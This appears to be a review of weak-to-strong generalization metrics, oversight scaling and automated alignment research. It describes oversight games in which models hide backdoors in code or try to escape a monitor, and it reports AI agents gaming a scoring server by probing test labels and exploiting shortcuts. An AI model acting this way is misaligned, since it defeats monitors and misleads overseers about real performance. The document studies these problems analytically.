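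EleutherAI suggests that ordinary finetuning may already bring out nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks. If so, the ceiling is higher than Burns and colleagues intended. They meant it to represent everything the strong model already knows, but finetuning on thousands of correct labels can also teach the model new things. A method that only brings out existing knowledge couldn't close the part of the gap that comes from this new knowledge.

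### Model pairs with little or no gap

PGR assumes that the ceiling model beats the supervisor. Guo and Yang (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, found supervisor-student pairs for which it doesn't. The table shows three of their results for ordinary finetuning, with Llama 3 8B as the student.

| Supervisor and test | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
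|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, moral judgments | 79.0% | 60.5% | 86.5% | −2.44 |
| Mistral 7B, school mathematics | 11.6% | 9.2% | 12.6% | −2.43 |
| Mistral 7B, common sense | 89.4% | 86.6% | 89.1% | invalid |

The first two PGRs are almost identical, although one student fell 18.5 points below its supervisor and the other only 2.4. In the third row, the supervisor outscored the ceiling model, so Guo and Yang left PGR blank. The formula would have given about 9.3 to a student that scored below both the supervisor and the ceiling model. When they filtered out uncertain labels, the student reached 90.0% and beat both, but the formula would have given it −2. Small gaps also make PGR noisy, so *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) averages the scores first and calculates PGR from the averages.

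*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) shows theoretically how such cases can arise in a simplified learning problem. Without pretraining, the strong model learns almost nothing, even from correct labels, so the ceiling is below the supervisor's performance. In that problem, the gap that PGR measures exists only because of pretraining.

A student can also score outside the expected range when the gap is normal. Yang, Ma and Liu (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, had small models supervise Llama 2 70B on mathematics problems that require written solutions. On MATH, a set of competition problems, one supervisor scored 11.6% and its student 10.0%, so PGR was negative. The paper also tested a method that selects better training examples and then has the student learn from the supervisor's errors. On the hardest problems, students trained this way beat the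 ceiling set by training on correct solutions, so that ceiling is evidently not the most that a strong model can achieve.

Yang and colleagues also tried a harder test, OlympicArena, to get closer to the target setting. They had answers for the 313 test problems but no solutions for the 6,020 training problems, so they couldn't train a ceiling model. The supervisor scored 11.8% and their best student 15.7%, but they couldn't calculate what share of the gap the student had closed. As tasks get harder, researchers may be unable to train a ceiling model even when they can still grade the results.

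### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use PGR, and in one experiment by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, AI agents raised it to 0.97. Many papers now report accuracies alongside it. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) does so for three of the original language datasets, with GPT-2 supervising Qwen-14B. PGR is in brackets.

| | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
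| Supervisor | 64.7% | 64.9% | 67.2% |
| Ordinary finetuning | 77.9% (46%) | 65.9% (4%) | 72.0% (21%) |
| Confidence loss | 82.2% (61%) | 62.2% (−11%) | 73.4% (27%) |
| Lang and colleagues' method | 83.3% (65%) | 68.6% (15%) | 75.1% (35%) |
| Ceiling | 93.4% | 89.9% | 89.7% |

The confidence loss helped on SciQ and hurt on BoolQ. With a better supervisor, Qwen-1.8B, it helped on BoolQ too. PGR can fall even when the student becomes more accurate. With the better supervisor, ordinary finetuning on SciQ produced a student with 88.1% accuracy, ten points higher than in the table, but its PGR was slightly lower, at 45%, because the supervisor's accuracy, which sets the floor, had also risen.

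Lang and colleagues train the student to predict whether it knows an answer, and let it use its own labels when it probably does. This training requires correct answers from other datasets, so the method also relies on ground truth.

Summaries of the field can hide how much PGR varies. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) defines PGR with negative values set to 0, so the −11% on BoolQ would become "no improvement". It also reports the original result as a PGR of around 0.8 on 22 language tasks. That is roughly the median for the confidence loss with a very weak supervisor and the largest student. Ordinary finetuning of the same pair recovered about a quarter of the gap.

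Part of a recovered gap may also come from facts the student learned from its supervisor. Burns and colleagues hoped that weak labels would instead bring out knowledge the student already had. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) tests 12 pairs of models on 15 of the original tasks and explains the gains partly by complementary knowledge, meaning that supervisor and student know different things. Human supervisors may have less to add when a model knows more than they do about nearly everything.

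Some researchers report the remaining distance to the ceiling in percentage points, which avoids dividing by a small gap. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) does this for reward models and also tests them on kinds of preferences not in their training data. On familiar preferences, the best method beat the ceiling by an average of 0.11 points. On unfamiliar ones, it fell 5.45 points short of a model trained on correct labels for those preferences. The weak labels caused 0.23 points of that shortfall. The other 5.22 would have remained even if the student had learned from correct labels on its original training data.

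## How the recovered fraction changes as models and capability gaps grow

Each PGR score describes one supervisor and one student. Nobody can measure PGR in the target setting, so any estimate there has to be extrapolated from how PGR changes as the capability gap between student and supervisor grows. Burns and colleagues trained supervisors and students of many sizes, and this trend differed between their three settings.

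On language tasks, PGR rose with the size of both the student and the supervisor. Even across the widest gaps, students recovered more than 20% of the gap, and the largest students often recovered more than half. In chess, PGR also rose with supervisor size, but for a given supervisor it fell as the student grew. In reward modelling, PGR stayed low at every size.

PGR can fall even as students become more accurate, because a more accurate student can also have a higher ceiling, as the ViT-B/8 image network did. PGR can also rise on an easy test because the ceiling is already close to 100% and only the student has room to improve. A PGR trend therefore depends on how fast both the student and the ceiling improve, and the raw scores are needed to tell the two apart.

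### Bootstrapping

Alignment researchers have long proposed crossing a large capability gap in small steps, which they call bootstrapping. People would align a model slightly more capable than themselves, use it to align a more capable one, and so on. Burns and colleagues tested this with chains of four models, in which each model labelled data for the next larger one.

In chess, bootstrapping raised PGR, especially for the largest students, and accuracy kept rising with student size instead of levelling off. In preliminary experiments, it helped only a little on language tasks and not at all in reward modelling. Burns and colleagues find this pattern unsurprising because PGR in chess was high across small gaps and low across large ones, so several small steps should work better than one large step. PGR was not higher across small gaps in the other two settings.

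The reward-modelling result is still slightly worse than that explanation implies. Suppose four models would score 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% after training on correct labels, and each step recovers a tenth of the gap between the supervisor's score and the student's ceiling. The second model then scores 51%, the third 52.9% and the fourth 55.6%, so the three steps together recover 19% of the whole gap, compared with 10% for a single direct step. Bootstrapping brought no improvement in reward modelling, so the steps must have recovered less than a tenth on average. A plausible reason is that the mistakes that survive the first step are the ones models learn most easily, so they also survive the later steps.

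### Where the student's advantage comes from

Theorists study weak-to-strong training in simpler problems, where a model predicts a number and its error is the squared distance from the true answer. They call the average error the excess risk. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) calculates PGR from excess risk instead of accuracy, so PGR is the fraction of the gap in risk between the supervisor and the ceiling model that the student closes.

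In Dong and colleagues' analysis, the weak supervisor, or teacher, learns from a small set of correct but noisy labels, and the noise causes most of its errors. They show that the student inherits these errors only where the two models rely on the same features, meaning properties of the input that the models learned to detect during pretraining. Their example is recognizing a car's brand. If the teacher uses the car's shape and the student uses the logo, the teacher's mistakes have no pattern that the student can detect, so they average out over many examples. If both use the shape, the student learns the mistakes.

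When noise dominates, this gives a lower bound on PGR:

PGR ≥ 1 − [k + (s/N)(w − k)] / w

Here w and s are the numbers of independent features that the teacher and student use, k measures how far the two sets overlap, and N is the number of examples that the teacher labels. In one of the paper's simulations, w is 200 and s is 100. With 10,000 labelled examples, the bound is 0.94 if k is 10 and 0.54 if k is 90. Unlimited examples would raise these values only to 0.95 and 0.55, because more labels don't remove errors in the shared features. The paper also reports that students learning to estimate people's ages from photographs had higher PGRs when they were less similar to their teachers.

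In the simulations, giving the teacher a larger number of correct labels made every model more accurate but could lower PGR. With enough of these labels, training the strong model directly on them beat weak-to-strong training. PGR doesn't measure this, because its floor is the teacher's performance, not that of a strong model trained on the same labels.

The theory assumes that both models could do the task almost perfectly with enough clean data, so it fits some supervisors better than others. In simulations where the noise was small enough that this assumption failed, some students no longer beat their teachers. A person who can't follow a long proof has a similar limitation, because their errors don't come from noise in their training and don't average out.

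### How far a student's error can fall below its teacher's

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) considers a teacher that is weak for a different reason: it has too few units. The teacher and student are both two-layer networks with fixed random weights in the first layer, so training adjusts only the second. The teacher learns the true function as well as its few units allow. The student has many more units, starts with an output of zero, and learns from the teacher's outputs for a limited time.

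The student can provably do much better than the teacher, but only up to a limit. If a model that always outputs zero has an error of 1, the student's error is at least three quarters of the square of the teacher's. With a teacher error of 0.01, the student's error can't fall below 0.000075. Bootstrapping through a chain of students lowers the limit only to a quarter of the square, or 0.000025.

The square follows from simple geometry. A teacher with a squared error of 0.01 reproduces the true function at 99% of its proper size and adds a spurious part unrelated to it. The missing 1% contributes 0.01², or 0.0001, to the squared error, and the spurious part contributes the other 0.0099. A good student learns the true part and stops before it learns the spurious part, but it can't restore the missing 1% because it is trained only to match the teacher's output.

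In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) find that a student can reach this limit, up to a constant factor, when the true function has a single level of complexity. Their result relies on an approximation for large networks that their simulations support but that they don't prove for this case. The student must also stop training at the right time, because it learns little if it stops too early and ends up with exactly the teacher's error if it trains forever. The right time depends on the complexity of the true function and the size of the teacher's error, neither of which an overseer without ground truth would know. If the function mixes simple and complex parts, those parts may need incompatible stopping times, and the improvement can be less than quadratic.

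The limit doesn't apply to a student whose trained layer already contains useful knowledge from pretraining, so it doesn't apply to the language models that Burns and colleagues tested.

*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines how fast error falls as the amount of training data grows. In this model, the student's error can fall at a faster rate than the teacher's only if the teacher's settings are suboptimal, for example because the teacher fits too much of the noise. In some cases, the student reaches the best rate that any method could guarantee, even though the teacher's error never approaches zero.

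The theories also differ on whether PGR rises or falls as the teacher improves. When the student's error is the square of the teacher's and the ceiling's error is negligible, PGR equals 1 minus the teacher's error, so better teachers give higher PGRs. In the model of Dong and colleagues, giving the teacher more data can lower PGR. PGR does not depend on the size of the capability gap alone in any of these results.

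### A PGR near 1 can hide a growing difference

Suppose a teacher answers 1% of questions wrongly, its student 0.01%, and the ceiling model 0.000001%. Then:

PGR = (0.01 − 0.0001) / (0.01 − 0.00000001) ≈ 0.99

If the teacher makes a million mistakes on 100 million questions, the student 10,000 and the ceiling model one, the student has closed about 99% of the gap but still errs 10,000 times as often as the ceiling model. Medvedev and colleagues warn that in their own results, too, PGR can approach 1 but is too coarse to show how much the student has improved.

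The next table extends the example to less and more accurate models. In each row, the student's error is the square of the teacher's, and the ceiling's error is the square of the student's. The last column gives the gap-closed fraction calculated from the base-10 logarithms of the models' errors.

| Teacher error | Student error | Ceiling error | PGR | Student errors per ceiling error | Fraction in powers of ten |
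|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.90 | 100 | 0.33 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.99 | 10,000 | 0.33 |
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 10⁻¹² | 0.999 | 1,000,000 | 0.33 |

Judged by PGR, weak supervision looks close to complete success. Judged by the ratio of errors, it appears to be falling further behind, and the last column shows no change. Someone who only wants few mistakes can ignore all three measures and look at the student's error. But a model in the middle row that makes a million decisions a day would still make 100 mistakes a day, while its ceiling model would make one every 100 days. If each mistake is serious, that difference matters more than the PGR of 0.99.

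Under Fogelson and colleagues' theorem on bounded scores, if one developer's computing power grows tenfold each year and another's twofold, both accuracies approach 100%, so the gap between them vanishes. But the leader's advantage measured by the logarithm of 1/error, which has no upper limit, grows by the same amount every year.

Something similar can happen to a student and its ceiling model. If the supervisor stays the same and the student's error approaches zero, PGR must approach 1, no matter how much faster the ceiling's error falls. The theorem doesn't cover PGR directly, though, because PGR can fall as models grow, as it did in chess. Fogelson and colleagues also warn that a gap on a bounded score usually widens before it shrinks. The data can therefore show divergence at first and convergence later, even though the underlying trend hasn't changed.

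### Success rates in oversight games

Win rates have the same problem. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of chess programs, which can keep getting stronger even though their win rate against people can't exceed 100%. Elo ratings, which measure chess players' strength, have no such limit. A player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to win about 10 games in 11.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, used Elo ratings to study how oversight changes with the capability gap. They had language models play four games between an overseer and a model trying to defeat oversight:

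- Mafia: five villagers talk and vote to find the one player who is secretly eliminating them.
- Debate: a judge reads two models arguing for opposite answers and picks one.
- Backdoor Code: one model hides a malicious function in a program, and the overseer inspects the code.
- Wargames: a fictional company's AI tries to escape over five simulated months while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates the outcome.

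Engels and colleagues gave each model two ratings per game, one as overseer and one as opponent. They then fitted lines relating these to the models' general ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chatbot answers. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, overseer ratings rose faster with general ratings than opponent ratings did. In Backdoor Code, opponent ratings rose faster, mainly because stronger models more often wrote working backdoors. Those backdoors were no harder to detect than those from weaker models.

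The paper uses these lines to estimate the chance of successfully overseeing a model 400 general Elo points stronger than the first trusted overseer. Oversight can proceed in several steps, as in bootstrapping, and succeeds only if every step does. The estimate assumes the number of steps that gives the highest chance of success. The last column below gives the success rate as a gap-closed fraction, with random play as the floor and certain success as the ceiling. Random play succeeds half the time in Debate and almost never in the other games.

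| Game | Estimated success rate | Share of the gap above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | about 3% |
| Mafia | 13.5% | about 13% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | about 10% |
| Wargames | 9.4% | about 9% |

Debate has by far the highest success rate but closes the smallest share of the gap, so its rank depends on the choice of floor. Oversight looks unreliable at this capability gap in both columns. The estimates get worse for stronger opponents, with Debate settling near 50%.

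Extra bootstrapping steps help only when an overseer has an advantage over an equally capable opponent. Suppose that advantage is worth 800 points, and each general Elo point is worth one point in the game. Crossing a 400-point gap then succeeds 91% of the time in one step and 94% in two 200-point steps. Without the advantage, those rates fall to 9% and 6%. The overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, so each of those must be high for bootstrapping to work.

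Engels and colleagues calculated the four success rates from fitted lines, assuming that the lines continue and that steps don't affect one another. Their experiments tested only single steps, and they told the models to behave deceptively. They also note that real attacks on software would be more complicated than their backdoors.

### Extrapolating to the target setting

There is a good case for using these trends to predict how oversight will work on future systems. The models in the original experiments differed by a factor of about ten million in pretraining computation, and PGR on language tasks rose with student size across that range. Two findings by Burns and colleagues may help explain this. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, despite having more capacity to do so. The largest models could also often do a task from five correctly answered examples about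 as well as after finetuning, which suggests that their knowledge is easy to bring out. If that continues, a weak supervisor may only need to indicate the task. With bootstrapping, researchers would also need to predict across only one small gap at a time, and they could check each prediction before the next step, at least while they still had answers to grade against.

This case depends mostly on the language tasks. Chess showed the opposite trend, and reward modelling, which is closest to how companies train chatbots, showed no improvement with size. Before extrapolating, a researcher would need to know which of these three settings the target resembles. The mechanism may not carry over either, because future models will probably copy people more easily than these students copied small language models. With human supervisors, greater size could therefore increase copying.

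The theoretical results are another reason for caution. In them, PGR depends on shared features, the kind of error the teacher makes, how well the teacher's training was tuned, and when the student stops training. All of these could differ between today's model pairs and a person overseeing a superhuman system, even if the measured gap looked like a continuation of earlier ones. Evidence on whether methods transfer between models is mixed. Methods that AI agents developed on small models failed to carry over to a production model in one project but worked on larger open models in another.

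A short extrapolation is more defensible. Researchers can predict the student's and ceiling's error rates, preferably in powers of ten, for the next model in a series and compare the predictions with the results. Repeated success would support predictions about similar tasks and somewhat larger gaps. It would be much weaker evidence about tasks that people can't grade, because researchers can't check their predictions there.

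## Automated researchers that raised the recovered fraction from 0.23 to 0.97

In April 2026, Wen and colleagues published an experiment in which AI agents spent a combined 800 hours trying to raise PGR in weak-to-strong training. A server scored their attempts as often as they submitted them, so the experiment also shows what can happen to a gap-closed score when agents optimize it directly.

### Nine agents and a scoring server

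The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, a language model with half a billion parameters, and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has 4 billion. Wen and colleagues built three testbeds of two-answer questions. In one, the models judged which of two chatbot replies people prefer; in another, whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct; and in the third, whether a program is correct. Each testbed had some test questions like the training data and some from a different or harder source. The harder mathematics questions, for example, came from AIME, an American school competition.

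For a human baseline, two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers:

- training the student on all the weak labels
- training it only on labels the supervisor was confident about
- drawing answers out of the strong model without using labels
- training the strong model to write critiques that help the supervisor

Their best PGR on the chat testbed was 0.23.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the chat testbed. Each had its own workspace and the code for the human baselines, and they shared findings on a forum and code through a common store. The workspaces did not contain the correct labels for the training or test questions. Agents sent their predictions to a separate server, which returned a PGR. Within five days they reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

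People still gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, and their PGR was almost triple the human baseline instead of more than four times it, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). Giving the agents a fixed workflow also made them do worse.

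The 0.23 is weak evidence of what human researchers can do, because the two authors spent a week tuning existing methods, while the agents had many more hours and could invent new ones. Still, $18,000 of computing and model use produced a much higher score than the authors' week of work.

### How one of the methods works

Wen and colleagues give pseudocode for five of the agents' methods, which had PGRs between 0.62 and 0.93. The highest-scoring of the five relies on a consistency check. A model that can identify the better of two chat replies should pick the same one when their order is swapped.

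1. Look for an opinion inside the strong model. The method shows the model each pair of replies in both orders and searches its internal activity for a signal that is confident and flips when the order flips. This search needs no labels. The signal doesn't indicate which end means "better", so the method picks the reading that agrees with the supervisor more often.
2. Decide which examples to trust. If the signal and the supervisor agree on a pair, that pair gets a weight based on whichever of them is more confident. If they disagree, the pair gets very little weight.
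3. Train the student briefly on the supervisor's labels, with trusted pairs appearing more often and each pair appearing in both orders.
4. Refine the student without labels. The method makes small random changes to the student's adjustable weights, tries the opposite changes too, and moves towards whichever make its verdicts more confident and more consistent on 200 training pairs.
5. Repeat all this with 16 random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in training. For each test question, average each student's verdicts over both orders, drop the most extreme students at either end and average the rest.

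The refinement step lets the student move away from its supervisor's mistakes, because it no longer has to match any labels. But a student can give the same verdict in both orders and still be wrong, for example if it always prefers the longer reply. Only the weak labels in the first three steps steer the method towards what people prefer, so it still depends on the supervisor being right often enough.

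### Did the ceiling model get the same help?

Averaging many models usually improves accuracy because some of their random errors cancel, and it would also help a model trained on correct labels. Wen and colleagues describe their ceiling only as the student trained on ground truth, and don't say whether it also averages 16 training runs or both orders of the replies. In the original weak-to-strong experiments, the ceiling was a single copy of the strong model.

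If the ceiling here was also a single model, the method's PGR is too high as a measure of what weak supervision achieves. The table shows the effect with invented accuracies, assuming averaging raises the student's accuracy and the ceiling by three points each.

| Comparison | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One student, one ceiling model | 60% | 76% | 80% | 0.80 |
| 16 students, one ceiling model | 60% | 79% | 80% | 0.95 |
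| 16 students, 16 ceiling models | 60% | 79% | 83% | 0.83 |

More generally, if the same help would widen the gap between supervisor and ceiling by a fraction e, the corrected PGR is the reported PGR divided by 1 + e. A reported 0.93 becomes about 0.85 if the gap widens by a tenth and 0.78 if it widens by a fifth. The correction could be smaller than in these examples, because a model trained on correct labels may have fewer random errors to cancel.

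An unequal ceiling affects the claim that the agents closed nearly the whole gap, but it can't explain their lead over the human baseline, because a higher ceiling would lower both PGRs in the same proportion. To find out how much of the lead came from averaging, someone would have to average 16 runs of the best human-tuned method as well.

### Transfer to mathematics, code and a production model

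The 0.97 comes from held-out data in the sense that the agents never received the correct labels for the chat test questions. However, they received scores on those questions throughout the search, so this is the easiest of the transfer tests.

Wen and colleagues then tested two of the agents' best ideas on mathematics and coding, tuning settings but not adding or removing parts of a method. The best idea had a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, where Anthropic reports that it still doubled the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 in mathematics but reduced performance in coding. It relied heavily on the strong model's answers before any training, which were much less accurate for code.

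These results are good evidence that the best idea does more than fit the chat data. They are weaker evidence about the target setting, since people normally tune a method's settings by checking its results against correct answers.

The last test was on Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system and data on which chat replies people find helpful. The best configuration improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Nobody can convert this gain into a PGR without the floor and ceiling for that test.

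Accounts of this test differ on which method failed. Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the winning method's effect vanished in production. But Wen and colleagues say the method tested was "one of" the top ideas, with a PGR of 0.78. If they are right, the failure is weak evidence of how the 0.97 method would do on a production model.

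The 0.78 method estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong, partly from how strongly the untrained strong model prefers one reply to the other, and then corrects the labels. On the production data, those preferences were too slight for the method to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out what the model knew, because they only had it choose between A and B with a single token, the unit of text a model produces at each step. They didn't try letting it reason first. They also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and datasets the agents worked with. Both explanations fit the evidence, and one trial isn't enough to distinguish them.

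### Raising the score without solving the problem

The agents found several ways for the student to get its answers without learning from its supervisor, and PGR is the same however the student got them.

Agents found some shortcuts in the data. In mathematics, the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so an agent could ignore the supervisor and pick that answer. The programs in the coding testbed came from several language models. An agent grouped them by the model that had probably written them and worked out which groups contained more correct programs. Agents also wrote and ran tests for the programs, which gave the right labels without using the supervisor or the student.

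Wen and colleagues had tried to prevent this, for example by balancing correct and incorrect programs at each level of difficulty so that a model couldn't guess from difficulty alone. They also expected test questions from different sources to help, but methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data still did well on those questions. A shortcut can be as common in the harder data as in the training data.

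Other tricks used the scoring server. Agents trained the same model with many random seeds, kept the highest-scoring version and used it to train the next generation. They also inferred the labels of the five questions they were least sure about by changing one answer at a time and checking whether PGR rose. On a test with 1,000 questions and a 20-point gap, each corrected answer would add 0.005 to PGR, so five would add at most 0.025, but an agent with unlimited submissions could correct more answers the same way.

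None of the authors had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the testbeds, the agents found new tricks. Anthropic says the authors detected and disqualified the entries that used them. Running the programs is easier to detect because it leaves obvious traces in the code, while training with several seeds is harder to detect because it is also normal research practice. SourcePulse's *automated-w2s-research* warns that agents using the released code may be able to reach the correct labels if they run directly on a researcher's own machine.

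### How unlimited scoring turns a test set into a validation set

Researchers use a validation set to choose between versions of a method and a test set to measure the version they chose. If scores on the test set influence which version they choose, it has become a validation set, even if nobody has seen any of its answers. Wen and colleagues say this happened to their test set.

The highest of many noisy scores is usually partly luck. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, the gap is 20 points and every attempt has a true accuracy of 75%. The standard error of each accuracy is about 1.4 points, or 0.07 on the PGR scale. If the errors are independent, the best attempt will on average exceed its true PGR by:

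| Attempts | Average excess in PGR |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.22 |

In practice these figures should be smaller, because all the attempts answer the same questions and similar models make many of the same mistakes. Luck of this size can't explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97, but it could account for much of the difference between, say, 0.85 and 0.97.

Differences between runs can be much larger than this. *ResearchGym* (2026), which tests agents on real AI research problems, reports one task where the best of three runs scored 80.4 but the average was 30.75. Reporting only the best run would have made the agent look reliable.

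Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions suppressed the tricks only when the limit was very strict, around ten submissions over hundreds of hours. With looser limits, the agents budgeted their submissions and kept using the tricks. Telling agents about a final test may work better. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), agents built programs to analyse recordings of Quran recitation. After reading one paragraph that disclosed the existence of a held-out test, they stopped memorizing answers, and the large difference in raw scores between agents disappeared. Otherwise, according to the paper, a single score will favour whichever agent is more willing to game it.

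A fresh test removes the luck from the reported score, but researchers still have to choose a method before they see the result. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) measures the difference between the run an agent picks by its validation score and the run that does best on the test. The difference was a particular problem when runs shared little information, possibly because each run had made its own validation set, so the scores weren't comparable.

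### What the 0.97 measures

Wen and colleagues conclude that AI agents can already automate research whose results can be scored with a metric, and that the main bottleneck is shifting from proposing ideas and running experiments to designing evaluations. They hope that better weak-to-strong methods could be used to train agents to judge research that is harder to grade. In *Import AI 454*, Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls the results a very early sign that AI research can be automated and notes that people still supplied the research directions.

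Results from other fields support the first part of this conclusion. In the Quran project, the best program made about a tenth as many errors on held-out recordings as the existing hand-built system, and has since replaced it in a working application. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) gave agents 25 scientific prediction tasks and 12 hours for each. The agents made measurable gains, mostly through better engineering rather than scientific reasoning.

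A more sceptical reading is that 0.97 measures how well the agents fitted one pair of models and one testbed. Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, calls the difference between a computable score and true quality the "proxy-quality gap", and cites this experiment as one where it is large. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) describes another problem, in which the average rises during a search while results on the hardest cases collapse. The chat score combined familiar and unfamiliar kinds of questions, so PGR could rise without an improvement on both.

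Wen and colleagues looked for one sign of overfitting. If the agents had been adding tricks that suited only the chat data, their methods should have kept getting more complicated. Complexity rose early in the search and then levelled off while PGR kept climbing. This makes it less likely that the agents were adding such tricks, but it doesn't rule out lucky seeds, because choosing a better seed adds no code.

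The agents probably found something useful, since a method that merely fitted the chat data would be unlikely to reach 0.94 in mathematics. But sceptics are right to doubt the 0.97, because it is the best score from a long search, measured on the same questions that guided the search, and perhaps against a ceiling that did not have the same advantages. The mathematics and coding results are better estimates of how well the best method would do on a new task with these two models, though they differ by a factor of two.

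Wen and colleagues recommend having agents search on several datasets at once and then testing the results on new ones. Chen and colleagues adopted a version of this in their August 2026 study, giving agents several benchmarks to optimize and keeping another hidden from them. Each new test needs its own correct answers, and it stops being new once its results influence the next search. If agents can use up tests faster than people can build them, evaluation design will be the bottleneck.

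## Safety headroom closed: automated researchers on ten alignment failures

In August 2026, four months after the experiment that raised PGR to 0.97, Chen and colleagues gave AI agents a different kind of alignment problem, one with no weak supervisor. The agents trained small open models to stop misbehaving in ways that public benchmarks already measure, such as deceiving users.

For each of ten failures, five agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the earlier results, described a new training method and submitted its code to a monitor, which rejected methods that used benchmark data or text written by a larger model. Each approved method was used to train a model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks. The agents knew the names of these benchmarks but saw none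 of the test questions.

### From one benchmark to several

Chen and colleagues call their measure safety headroom closed. Benchmark scores run from 0 to 1, so for each benchmark:

headroom closed = (trained score − untrained score) / (1 − untrained score)

If the benchmark measures how often a model behaves well, safety headroom closed is the share of the model's failures that training removes. Raising good behaviour from 50% to 75% halves the failures, as does raising it from 80% to 90%, so both score 0.5.

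Unlike PGR, this fraction doesn't require training a ceiling model, and it can't exceed 1. Chen and colleagues also avoided tiny denominators by using only models that scored below 0.9 on every benchmark for the failure in question.

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fractions, so they couldn't get a high score by fixing the easy benchmarks and neglecting a hard one. Suppose a method closes 0.9, 0.9 and 0.05 of the headroom on three benchmarks. The arithmetic mean is 0.62, but the geometric mean, which is the cube root of the product, is 0.34. Raising the weakest fraction from 0.05 to 0.10 would lift the geometric mean to 0.43, while raising one of the others from 0.9 to 1 would lift it only to 0.36. With the arithmetic mean, the second improvement would be worth twice as much as the first.

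If any benchmark stays at the untrained score or falls below it, the overall score is zero. (Without such a rule, two negative fractions would multiply to a positive number.)

The geometric mean is also very sensitive to chance when one of the fractions is near zero. The benchmarks average about 200 test examples. If the untrained model gets 100 of 200 right, one more correct answer closes 1% of the headroom. When the other two fractions are 0.9, that answer raises the overall score from 0 to 0.20.

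### The capability check

A method also had to pass a check on three tests of general ability: MMLU, school mathematics and instruction following. The method failed if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any test lay entirely below the untrained model's. With only 200 to 300 questions per test, this check can miss a drop of more than ten percentage points.

Scores for following instructions fell under all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points under five of them, and every method passed. Noise alone would make all ten scores fall about 1 time in 1,000 if the results were independent, but they aren't fully independent because some failures share a model. The mathematics score also fell by 10 points under the method for reward hacking.

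Anthropic's summary says that the agents improved scores on the benchmarks "without degrading capabilities". The web version of the paper, by Chen and colleagues, uses the more cautious phrase "largely preserving". The paper's appendix is the most accurate, since it says the check rules out a collapse in capability but doesn't show that capability is unchanged.

### Results by failure

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Headroom closed |
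|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says something it privately knows to be false when pressured | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% |
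| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief | 26% |

These figures don't rank the failures by difficulty, because each failure has its own benchmarks and the agents worked on five different models. The low score for sycophancy also comes partly from the geometric mean. The winning method closed 68% of the headroom on one benchmark and 33% on another, so its overall score of 26% implies about 8% on the third. The arithmetic mean would have been about 36%.

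### Hidden benchmarks, larger models and audits

For each failure, Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark from the agents. In all ten cases, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Chen and colleagues then used that benchmark to choose among the leading methods and applied the chosen methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, where the gains held.

The hidden benchmark was sometimes similar to the ones the agents optimized. For power seeking, it was a different set of games from the same benchmark. A single hidden benchmark can also miss poor generalization. When agents optimized only one prompt-injection benchmark, their best method closed 71% of the headroom there and 69% on the hidden benchmark, but 2% and −12% on two other prompt-injection benchmarks. This is a good reason to optimize several benchmarks at once.

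The most independent test was Petri, an open-source auditing tool. One AI model invents a scenario and tries to provoke the failure in a conversation of one, three or five turns with the model under test. An AI judge then rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. Models trained with the chosen methods scored better than the untrained models for almost every failure and conversation length.

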